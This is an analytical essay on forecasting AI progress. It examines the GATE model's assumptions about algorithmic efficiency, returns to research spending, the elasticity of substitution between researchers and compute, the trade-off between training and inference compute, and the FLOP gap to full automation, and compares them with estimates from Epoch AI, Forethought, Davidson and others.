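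For forecasters, the main consequence is that slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Using figures from the first version of the study, Forethought calculates that between 2017 and 2025 efficiency doubled about every 7 months (3.3× a year) for models that kept up with the growth in compute, and about every 13 months (1.9× a year) at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the gain at constant compute came from the invention of the Transformer, so even the slower rate would be optimistic for a period without a comparable breakthrough.

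Small developers have gained less from the same inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in total, less than the 32-fold improvement from ten years of Moore's law. Small developers are also less likely to discover improvements of this kind, since their experiments may show no benefit. The benefit is easier to see at larger scales, and Forethought suggests that in 2026 even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

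This affects proposals to slow AI by limiting compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, it falls 27-fold in three years, and a fixed cap on training runs soon becomes much less restrictive. At 1.9× a year, it falls about sevenfold. Forethought concludes that a cap would stay effective longer than people have assumed. Sanderson and colleagues stress that restrictions on chips can't stop every improvement, because some algorithms help small runs too. Both can be right, and they disagree about how large the remaining gains would be.

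Scale dependence probably doesn't explain the most recent progress. Epoch AI argues that capabilities kept improving over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### What one number leaves out

*GATE* acknowledges that a single index also combines advances that make existing capabilities more efficient with advances that make new ones possible. Multi-query attention is a clear example of the first kind. Sanderson and colleagues report that, in the original study, the technique hardly changed training efficiency but made generating text about twelve times faster. That lets more copies of a model run on the same chips without making the model more capable.

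At the other extreme, an old algorithm may stop improving before it reaches the new one's performance. No amount of extra compute would then make up the difference, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined or, informally, infinite.

Some innovations make large runs possible. Patel and Han argue that this was the main contribution of research on model design, because large runs often fail when training becomes unstable or memory runs out. A technique that prevents such failures may show no gain in a small experiment, even though a developer couldn't train a frontier model without it. *GATE* warns that AI could reach its automation thresholds earlier or later than predicted because it ignores how efficiency gains vary with scale.

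Data is a separate input that more chips don't supply. The equation from the Chinchilla study predicts a model's error from its parameters N and training tokens D:

*error = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69*

If D stops growing, a larger model reduces only the first term. With 10 trillion tokens, each used once, the second term stays at 0.094 however large the model is, so the total error can't fall below 1.784. A developer with enough data could reach that error with about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 85 trillion tokens. According to the equation, a developer with only 10 trillion tokens can't do better than that by buying more compute, but an index of effective compute would still count every extra operation in full.

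Developers can loosen this limit by reusing data, generating synthetic data or paying people to produce more. Patel and Han point out that most of the datasets they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection can't yield gains forever. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a separate input to capability and a possible bottleneck. They also cite Ho and colleagues' argument that most algorithmic progress reduces the amount of data a model needs.

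Data on how people do their jobs may be harder to obtain than text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow a rapid acceleration in AI progress but not prevent it.

The last omission is the time training takes. Training updates the parameters many times, and each update must finish before the next can begin. Additional chips can share the work within an update, but the data they exchange takes time to travel between them. *GATE* cites a 2024 study by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, which found that these delays could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP.

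Those limits are fairly close. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, they would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about two years and 10³¹ in about six. The limits apply to physical operations, so better algorithms could still raise effective compute after runs reached them, but spending more on chips would help much less.

### Where a single index still works

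*GATE* defends its index on practical grounds, arguing that few factors predict AI progress at scale as accurately as compute adjusted for better algorithms. This defence is strongest for developers near the frontier whose compute keeps growing at its past rate, because historical estimates of algorithmic progress already include any gains that came from scale. A forecaster who projects compute and algorithmic progress together therefore doesn't need to separate out those gains.

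Measured efficiency gains also depend less on scale when the reference algorithm is recent. The scaling curves of 2017 Transformers and today's are nearly parallel, at least in small runs, so one number describes the difference between them fairly well. Comparing today's models with LSTMs overstates the problem of scale dependence for someone forecasting the next two years.

Treating the gain as constant also causes only a modest error over small increases in compute. Suppose that a new design had the same advantage in slope over Transformers as Transformers had over LSTMs. Its gain would rise by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in its compute. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about seventeen months, and a factor of 2.4 is well within the existing uncertainty about algorithmic progress. Over six orders of magnitude, however, the forecast would be wrong by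 a factor of about 200.

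## What spending on AI research returns

*GATE* forecasts algorithmic progress with the same form of research equation that it uses for chips: *growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ*, where S is algorithmic efficiency and R is annual spending on AI software research. S starts at 1 in 2025 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year, which doubles it every year. The other defaults are spending of $5 billion, λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32, and together these values give θ = 0.0307. The returns to research spending, λ/φ, are about 0.44, compared with 1.8 for hardware in the same model. In the long run, each doubling of the research budget produces less than half a doubling of efficiency.

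### What the defaults imply

If spending stayed at $5 billion a year, growth would fall to about 33% by the time efficiency had risen tenfold, which would take almost five years. To keep growth at 70%, the budget would have to rise almost fivefold every year, passing $600 billion after three years and reaching $3 trillion after four.

*GATE* also puts a ceiling on algorithmic efficiency, which slows growth in the same way as the ceiling on hardware. The paper gives two values for it, 10⁴ and 10⁵ times the starting level:

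| Improvement in S since the start | Growth with spending fixed, no ceiling | With a ceiling of 10⁴ | With a ceiling of 10⁵ | Annual budget that keeps growth at 70%, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% | $5 billion |
| 10-fold | 33% | 25% | 27% | $970 billion |
| 100-fold | 16% | 8% | 10% | $190 trillion |
| 1,000-fold | 8% | 2% | 3% | $36,000 trillion |

The budget in the third row exceeds the world's annual output. Under these defaults, algorithms can't keep improving at their present pace for more than a few years, however much anyone spends.

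That conclusion depends mostly on one conversion factor. *GATE* starts from a return of 1.25, which it takes as typical of the software results in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to measure returns to research. It combines this with λ = 0.4, from the chess program Stockfish, to get φ = 0.32. It then multiplies λ by the conversion factor, 0.35, assuming that doubling the budget buys only 27% more research labour. The same step was a mistake for chips, where the starting figure was already a return per dollar, but it makes more sense here because the λ from Stockfish describes human labour.

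But AI companies also spend research money on computation, which gets cheaper every year, so 0.35 looks too low for the whole budget. If money bought research input one for one, the return per dollar would be 1.25. To keep growth at 70%, spending would then have to rise by 75% a year instead of almost fivefold.

The $5 billion starting budget covers only salaries, for an assumed 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. Anthropic alone spent nearly twice that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though only part of it went to research. The starting budget doesn't affect how growth responds to a doubling of spending, because θ adjusts to match the initial growth rate. But setting the budget this low makes a doubling look much cheaper than it is, which matters in a model where a planner decides how much research to buy.

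### Conflicting values in the paper

The paper is inconsistent about three of these parameters. Its table lists a default of 0.0625 for λ, which is outside the listed range of 0.14 to 1. The matching row for hardware has 0.14 as the default and 0.0625 as the lower bound, so the two values are probably swapped in the software row. This makes a large difference, because with λ at 0.0625 the budget would have to grow 36-fold a year to keep efficiency growing at 70%.

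The text also gives initial spending as $10 billion, but its arithmetic produces the $5 billion in the table, and the calculation of θ uses $5 billion. The ceiling is harder to determine because no later calculation in the paper shows which value was intended. Epoch AI's online guide to the model refers readers to the paper for the reasoning behind the model's parameters.

Both ceilings are lower than two of the paper's three arguments for them suggest. The first argument is an estimate that a leading image classifier used about ten orders of magnitude more computation than the minimum needed to match it. The second is that Davidson's median estimate for training human-level AI, 10³⁶ FLOP, is twelve orders of magnitude above the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs in thirty years. The third is that efficiency has risen by about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and will more likely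 than not rise by another four. This supports the lower ceiling only if efficiency stops improving as soon as it has made that probable gain.

### Estimates from chess and other software

Erdil and colleagues had frequent measurements of Stockfish's playing strength from 2013 to 2024. They converted gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, into gains in efficiency using the known benefit of running the program on faster hardware. In their formula, a gain of 99 Elo points is equivalent to doubling the computation. They then fitted the research equation to the series with a statistical model that allows for random variation and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted neural networks.

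The resulting return for chess is about 0.83, well below the 1.25 in *GATE*. *GATE* takes λ from chess but the return from a wider group of programs. If it also used the chess return, φ would be 0.48 and the return per dollar would fall from 0.44 to 0.29. The wider group includes computer vision, where data are much scarcer. For fields with so little data, Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian methods, which combine a few observations with prior assumptions about the parameters.

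Even plentiful data may not be enough, as the same survey shows with US productivity from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort grew 5.15%, so dividing the first by the second gives a return of 0.27. A fitted statistical model gives 0.25. But the two series rose together so closely that the 67 years of data are about as informative about λ and φ separately as three independent observations. In 6 of 100 resampled versions of the data, the best estimate of λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity at all.

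AI researchers face the same problem with a much shorter history, in which efficiency, staff and computation all grew quickly together.

### Why a return of 1 matters

These estimates are of interest largely because they indicate whether the return is above 1. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling algorithmic efficiency would let twice as many systems run, which would double the research input. Progress would then speed up if the return were above 1, because the extra research would more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next improvement, and slow down if it were below 1.

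When the return is close to the threshold of 1, growth speeds up or slows down gradually. With λ = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by 6% if the return were 1.25, and lower it by 6% if the return were 0.83. The threshold doesn't apply while people do the research. Efficiency can then grow steadily with a return of 0.5, as long as research input grows twice as fast as efficiency.

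The threshold applies to the return per unit of research input, so it isn't comparable to the 0.44 in *GATE*, which is a return per dollar spent.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the evidence on returns is consistent with progress speeding up. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Eth and Davidson's work is therefore not an independent check on those estimates. Besiroglu also co-wrote the survey with the chess result.

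### What counts as research input

Every estimate of the return depends on how input is defined. As with chips, a narrow definition can give a lower return than a broad one. Erdil and colleagues also warn that a count of researchers can miss growth in the computation used for experiments. If more computation caused some of the progress, dividing progress by growth in staff alone overstates each researcher's productivity.

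Cunningham and colleagues include computation by combining three inputs: human researchers, experimental compute, and the inference compute that runs AI systems used in research. Their measure is:

*return to research = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort*

Research effort grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. The weights are spending shares because a company that minimises its costs buys more of each input until the last dollar spent on each adds the same progress. An input's share of the budget then equals the percentage increase in research effort from using 1% more of that input. If the company misjudges what its inputs are worth, the shares reflect its beliefs instead.

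Nobody outside the companies knows the shares. The following example assumes that 30% of research spending goes on researchers, 60% on experimental compute and 10% on inference:

| Input | Share of spending | Growth per year | Logarithmic growth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 30% | 2.5× | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Experimental compute | 60% | 3.3× | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Inference | 10% | 10× | 2.30 | 0.23 |
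| Research effort | 100% | 3.4× | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The growth rate for researchers is the middle of the two- to threefold range that Cunningham and colleagues cite for staff at leading developers. Experiments are assumed to grow with the world's stock of AI chips, and the inference figure is invented. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.10, the return is 1.10/1.22, or 0.90.

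The table below repeats the calculation for other estimates of algorithmic progress and compares it with a measure that counts only researchers:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return, counting researchers only | Return, counting all three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (small training runs) | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 2.5× (frontier pre-training) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3× | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 3.5× | 1.37 | 1.03 |
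| 10× | 2.51 | 1.89 |

At 3× a year, the return is above or below 1 depending only on which input is used. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress affects the return even more. The first two rows use rates that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Gundlach and colleagues. If the gap between these two rates comes from larger training runs, the frontier rate includes progress that the developer obtained by buying more chips, and wrongly attributes it to research.

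Cunningham and colleagues settle on a return of 1, assuming that efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple each year. They leave out inference because its share was probably small when the efficiency estimate was made, but it may no longer be small enough to ignore. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding inference had grown 100-fold as a share of its research compute over six months. Even if inference averaged only 5% of the research budget, a 100-fold increase would add 0.23 to the logarithmic growth of research effort in half a year.

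A sudden change of this kind also undermines the method, which works only when growth has been steady. Suppose the true return is 1.25, with research effort growing at a rate of 0.56 and efficiency at 0.7. If the growth rate of research effort then doubled to 1.12, efficiency would still grow at 0.7 at first, and the measured return would fall to 0.63. That measure would take years to recover, even though research was as productive as before.

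Total research spending, adjusted for prices, is another measure of research effort. Suppose spending triples and 70% of it goes on computation. If wages stay flat and chips become 49% more cost-effective, research effort grows about fourfold. Better chips therefore help algorithmic research too. *GATE* leaves out this link because its software research depends only on dollars. Adjusting for prices is difficult because no standard price index covers AI research, where wages and chip prices move in opposite directions.

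Researchers can also estimate the cost of progress directly from contests to train a small model quickly. In one such contest, NanoGPT, each 1% increase in speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour, according to a METR estimate based on interviews with contributors and reported by Cunningham and colleagues. At that rate, doubling the speed would cost about $175,000. Tracking how this cost changes over time would directly measure how quickly improvements get harder to find, at least for one small task.

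### How much compute goes to experiments

Experiments appear to use most of the computation that AI developers devote to research and training. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training runs of released models. The other 90% went to experiments, which in this estimate include any training that did not directly shape a public product. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios from Denain and Wu (2026) for Chinese companies, and from Morrison and colleagues (2026) for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

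These figures are shares of compute, but the formula for research effort requires shares of total spending, including salaries. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Cottier and colleagues (2024) put researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of training models. Experiments are also a very broad category, in which a failed attempt at a large model counts the same as a hundred small tests of a new algorithm, although the two may teach researchers very different amounts.

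A company that spends 90% of its compute on experiments could stop them all and make its final training run ten times as large without buying more chips. But it would give up most of its algorithmic research, so this could raise effective compute only for a while.

The same share also affects how much a slowdown in chip spending would slow algorithmic progress. If compute stopped growing in the example above, only the number of researchers would still grow, and the growth rate of research effort would fall from 1.22 to 0.27. With a return of 0.90, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 1.3-fold a year instead of threefold. This assumes that each input keeps a constant share of the budget, which is true only for a particular degree of substitution between people and chips.

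### Whether researchers can replace compute

Better researchers might choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. But eventually someone has to test an idea at scale, and perhaps no amount of thought can replace that test. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs a company uses when their relative price changes by 1%.

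To see what σ does, suppose that labour and experimental compute start with equal weight in research, and labour then grows while compute stays fixed:

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. This version of the analysis gives the σ of 2.58 in the table's first row.

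Their second version assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, so the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. That number depends on research compute divided by training compute. Cheaper chips don't make these experiments cheaper if models grow faster than prices fall. This version estimates σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

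Whitfill and Wu repeated both analyses with different data and methods:

| Test | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but in the fifth row σ is 0.89, which makes compute and labour weak complements. That estimate is too close to 1 to rule out substitution.

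The weakest input is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for it, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. You's estimate for the same company and year puts spending on research compute at nine times spending on training compute, perhaps because the reported "training" included runs that never led to a released model. Using the wrong ratio would not change σ if the true ratio was constant, but it could change σ a great deal if the true ratio shifted over the decade.

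The assumption weakens the second version most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Training compute then also appears on both sides of their regression and cancels out, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with wages and chip prices. The result near zero is therefore weak evidence that researchers can't replace experiments. The first version has better data, but only 27 observations from four companies, many with estimated wages.

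The value of σ largely determines whether research by AI could speed itself up on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu calculate that if σ is above 1, a return to research above 1 is enough. If σ equals 1, the return multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1, so a return of 1.25 would require a share above 80%. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

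Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips can support a growing number of them. This is true of experiments that aim at a fixed level of performance, but not if researchers must test each idea at the scale of the newest models, because better algorithms improve the experiment and the final training run in the same proportion.

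The disagreement is therefore about how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Small experiments would miss algorithms that, like the Transformer, seem to show most of their benefit in large runs. However, Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that nobody gets better at extrapolating. If AI researchers could learn from experiments a tenth of the usual size, the same chips could run ten times as many experiments.

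A shortage of people can limit research in a similar way when computation is plentiful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers AI that can do a share α of research tasks, while humans must do the rest. With L human researchers and unlimited effective compute, research capacity can't exceed:

*L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))*

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks and is below 1. If σ is 0.5, AI that can do half the tasks raises research capacity at most fourfold, and AI that can do 90% raises it at most 100-fold. If σ is 0.2, the limits are 2.4-fold and 18-fold.

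Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence on substitution between labour and compute as inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get, or use AI labour to make this experiment cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling only the researchers raises research effort by 47% when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58 and not at all when it is zero, so even rough answers could reveal the difference.

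## From effective compute to AI capability

A forecaster's projections of chips, hardware and algorithms give a quantity of effective FLOP. To turn this into a forecast of capability, the forecaster has to divide the computation between training and inference, then estimate what a system with that much computation can do.

### Paying once or paying at every use

The cost of training a model is fixed, while the cost of running it, called inference, grows with use. Developers can lower the cost of inference by spending more on training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes one method, overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than Chinchilla's rule recommends. The smaller model is cheaper to run because the computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

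The Chinchilla equation gives an idea of the price. For a budget of 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the equation's best model has 70 billion parameters and 7.7 trillion training tokens. Smaller models can reach the same error, but they need more training:

| Parameters | Training compute for the same error | Compute per token in use | Tokens of use that repay the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1× | 1× | – |
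| 35 billion | 1.2× | 0.5× | 10 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 2.9× | 0.25× | 58 trillion |
| 8.75 billion | 101× | 0.125× | 2,600 trillion |

The first halving is well worth doing for any widely used model, but the third would need about 6,200 trillion tokens of training data, far more than any developer has.

Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* gives the example of a developer who spends 10²⁶ FLOP on training and 10²⁶ on inference, within the range where training compute can substitute for inference compute. Doubling inference compute doubles the output, because twice as many copies run. Doubling training compute instead has the same effect, because each copy then needs half as much compute to do the same work. A developer who doubled both would get four times the output for twice the compute, which favours large developers.

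### Buying capability with inference

A model can also use more inference compute to match a model that had more training, either by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer or by reasoning at length before answering. In *GATE*, multiplying inference compute by ι is equivalent to multiplying training compute by ι^(1/m), so with the default m of 2, 100 times the inference compute is equivalent to ten times the training compute.

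The exchange rate comes from *Trading off compute in training and inference*, in which Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared several techniques, including pruning (removing parts of a trained model) and step-by-step reasoning. They estimated that one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute could save about one order of magnitude of training compute. *GATE* lets inference compute rise by up to five orders of magnitude. Four come from the middle of Villalobos and Atkinson's range of two to six, which depends on the task, and the fifth comes from undoing overtraining. With m at 2, the maximum increase is worth 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute.

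Using that extra capability takes a lot of computation, so AI may be able to do a job long before there are enough chips to use it widely. In *GATE*, a "digital worker" (enough computation to replace one person at a task) needs at least 10¹⁵ effective FLOP a year for the easiest tasks and 10²⁴ for the hardest. The second figure is the human brain's estimated computation, about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, multiplied by 10 to 100 because the brain is so efficient. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year. With the algorithms of 2025, this would support 600,000 digital workers on the hardest tasks if the model had enough training. If its training fell short by the full 2.5 orders of magnitude, the same chips would support six.

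Reasoning models have since provided more evidence on the exchange rate. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or 14 times as many. That is about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although MIRI puts it at 1.4, and both figures fit the 2023 estimate.

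However, tokens are an imperfect measure of computation. If the developers had followed Chinchilla's rule, the models with less training would also have had about a third as many parameters, and the extra inference would have taken only 4.5 times as much computation. *GATE*'s default would require 100 times as much. One score on one benchmark isn't enough to determine the exchange rate, but the default may be too pessimistic for problems of this kind.

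The formula also assumes that the exchange rate doesn't depend on how developers train the model. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces OpenAI's results for o1, an early reasoning model, whose score on a mathematics competition rose with either more reinforcement learning or more inference. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well, so it probably changes how much an extra token of inference improves the model's performance.

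Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote that essay, has argued that the shift from pre-training to inference creates a lasting economic burden, because developers can't spread inference costs over many uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly. If it fell tenfold a year, an answer that needed 100 times the usual inference would fall to the usual price in two years. This weakens Ord's argument about tasks that AI can already do, but each new set of tasks at the frontier could still start out expensive.

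### Fixing an end point

One way to turn effective compute into capability is to guess how much it would take to automate everything, and then draw a line back to the present. *GATE* ranks all labour tasks by difficulty and assumes that AI automates them in that order:

*share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C_start) / (log T − log C_start)*

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for inference. T is the amount needed for AI to automate every task, and C_start is the amount at which AI begins to automate more than its initial share of tasks, f₀, which is 10%. The FLOP gap is the distance from C_start to T in orders of magnitude.

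By default, T is 10^36.5 effective FLOP. *GATE* sets the FLOP gap at 0.55 of the distance from the largest run at the start of 2025, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to T. (The accompanying text also gives 0.52, but its calculation supports 0.55.) The distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude, so the gap is 5.9, and each order of magnitude within it automates another 15% of tasks:

| Compute adjusted for inference (C), in effective FLOP | Training run needed with maximum inference | Share of tasks AI can automate |
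|---|---|---|
| 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 | 10% |
| 10³² | 10^29.5 | 32% |
| 10³⁴ | 10^31.5 | 62% |
| 10³⁶ | 10^33.5 | 92% |
| 10^36.5 | 10³⁴ | 100% |

The value of T comes from Cotra's biological anchors report. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, yet Grok 4 cannot do every job. Any estimate based on the brain therefore depends on how much less efficiently machines learn, which nobody knows. *GATE*'s range for T runs from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, a factor of 100 million.

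To support such comparisons, *GATE* cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1976 that the human visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the machine vision systems of the day. At the pace of Moore's law, that gap would have closed around 2016, which is roughly when machine vision became impressive. The match is striking, but it is a single case chosen after the result was known.

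The default also seems to mix two base years. Cotra's requirements, which Davidson reused, assume 2020 algorithms, while *GATE* measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms and appears to copy the number without converting it. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, 10^36.5 FLOP in 2020 terms would be about 10^34.1 in 2025 terms. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, correcting this would move full automation more than two years earlier.

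Davidson's end point is AI that can do all cognitive tasks, whereas *GATE* applies a similar number to all labour and acknowledges that it doesn't distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones. A brain-based estimate of training compute doesn't indicate how soon companies could build enough robots for the manual work.

### The evidence for the FLOP gap

*GATE*'s FLOP gap depends partly on a forecast of when automation will happen, which the model is itself supposed to help predict. *GATE* cites work suggesting that AI could automate a substantial share of tasks within a decade. It then assumes that compute grows by five orders of magnitude in a decade, which puts C_start at about 10^30.5 and the gap at about six orders of magnitude.

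Five orders of magnitude in a decade is also too slow, because it amounts to 3.2-fold growth a year, and training compute alone has grown four- to fivefold a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the largest run passes C_start in less than five years, and maximum inference would make that happen even sooner.

Davidson, who measures the gap from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, instead combined several indirect arguments:

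| Evidence | Reasoning | Implied gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of existing AI in 2023 | 300 times more effective compute would still not have been enough for 20% of tasks | Below 9 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Two more improvements as large as the one between them, each needing about 300 times the compute | 5 |
| Brain size and IQ | A brain ten times larger would gain about 120 IQ points | 1–2 |
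| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Reorganising work around partial automation may be almost as hard as automating all of it | Smaller |
| Length of tasks | Training on month-long tasks may need far more compute than training on ten-second ones | Above 5 |

Davidson's best guess of four is a compromise between these, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible. The argument from brain size is the weakest. It extends the finding that a 10% larger brain adds about five IQ points to a tenfold increase, far outside the range of human brains. Davidson calls this extrapolating "heroically". The argument also doesn't account for AI being excellent at some tasks and poor at others, which would widen the gap. The comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at least uses real AI systems, but it relies on his impression of how many more such steps are needed.

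Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude would be a fraction of 0.37 in *GATE*, below its range of 0.4 to 0.8. The two models' gaps start at slightly different points. When both are measured from 20% of tasks, Davidson's gap is 4 orders of magnitude and *GATE*'s is 5.3, so effective compute must grow about 20 times more in *GATE* to finish the same transition.

Both numbers are hard to check against existing systems because nobody has a reliable measure of the share of tasks that AI can do. Even *GATE*'s initial 10% comes from economic data, such as computing's share of world output and a study of automation between 1987 and 2017, most of which didn't involve modern AI.

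### Fitting observed scores

The second approach uses observable capability scores. Cunningham and colleagues regress models' Epoch Capabilities Index scores on the logarithm of their training compute and find a slope of about 6.5 points per e-fold (a 2.72-fold increase in compute). That is about 15 points per tenfold increase, or 4.5 per doubling.

By this slope, the reported one-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 corresponds to 17% more effective compute. Davidson's FLOP gap would correspond to 60 points, two and a half times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody has established which score corresponds to automating a fifth of cognitive tasks, so the slope gives the size of the gap but not the scores at which it starts and ends.

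The best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Given the slope, effective compute must be growing about tenfold a year if it drives the index. If training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, algorithms account for the remaining 2× to 2.5×, just below the usual estimate of 3× for pre-training. If training compute has grown more slowly since 2024, algorithms must have improved faster.

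The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the reasoning is partly circular. A regression across models attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute, because compute grew as algorithms improved. The same slope is then used to estimate how much of the progress came from algorithms. In the extreme case, every model would lie exactly on one line relating score to compute, even though algorithms improved throughout. The estimate would then attribute all progress to compute.

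The slope of 0.168 that Ho and colleagues found within families of Meta's models avoids this problem. It is in different units, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart. The same two models are about 24 points apart on the index, so the slope is worth around 9 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 15. The choice makes a large difference to the check:

| Growth in training compute per year | Algorithmic progress needed at 15 points per tenfold | Algorithmic progress needed at 9 points per tenfold |
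|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2× | 9× |
| 4× | 2.5× | 12× |
| 2× | 5× | 23× |
| None | 10× | 46× |

Progress before 2024 is a reason to prefer the lower slope. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier advanced about half as fast before spring 2024 as it did afterward, at roughly 8 points a year on the index. With a slope of 15, that implies 3.4-fold annual growth in effective compute, which is less than the growth in training compute alone, so algorithms would have had to get worse. A slope of 9 implies 7.7-fold growth, which leaves a plausible 1.5× to 1.9× annual improvement from algorithms. But the date and size of the acceleration are uncertain, because the method used to detect it also finds accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that have none.

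The lower slope also has weaknesses, since none of the Llama models behind it is a reasoning model and the three families give values from about 6 to 11 points per tenfold increase. A forecaster can reasonably use either slope as long as compute and algorithms keep their historical pace, but if growth in compute slows, the slope of 15 predicts a much larger loss of progress than the slope of 9.

Cunningham and colleagues also assume that algorithms and compute affect capability only through their product. They note that if efficiency gains depend on scale, this assumption would fail and the regression would measure the effect of compute but not of algorithms. Because the check relies on this assumption, it can't confirm that effective compute is the right measure.

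### GPT-5 and the missing inputs

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released less than six months earlier. Yet in Ho and colleagues' data, GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about 13 index points. Algorithmic efficiency would have had to rise at least sevenfold with the higher slope, or 28-fold with the lower one, to produce that gain with no more compute.

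Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 also reasons at length before answering. At *GATE*'s default exchange rate, using 55 times more inference compute would account for a sevenfold gain without better algorithms. At a one-to-one rate, seven times more would be enough. Part of the apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from using more compute per answer.

GPT-4.5 was also behind the frontier when it appeared. OpenAI's o1 had scored 2.28 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 0.37 units higher eight months later. That is a pace of about 0.55 units a year, almost exactly the frontier's average in Ho and colleagues' data. Extending the trend in scores would have predicted GPT-5's score well, even though a forecast based on the size of its training run would have shown no improvement over GPT-4.5.

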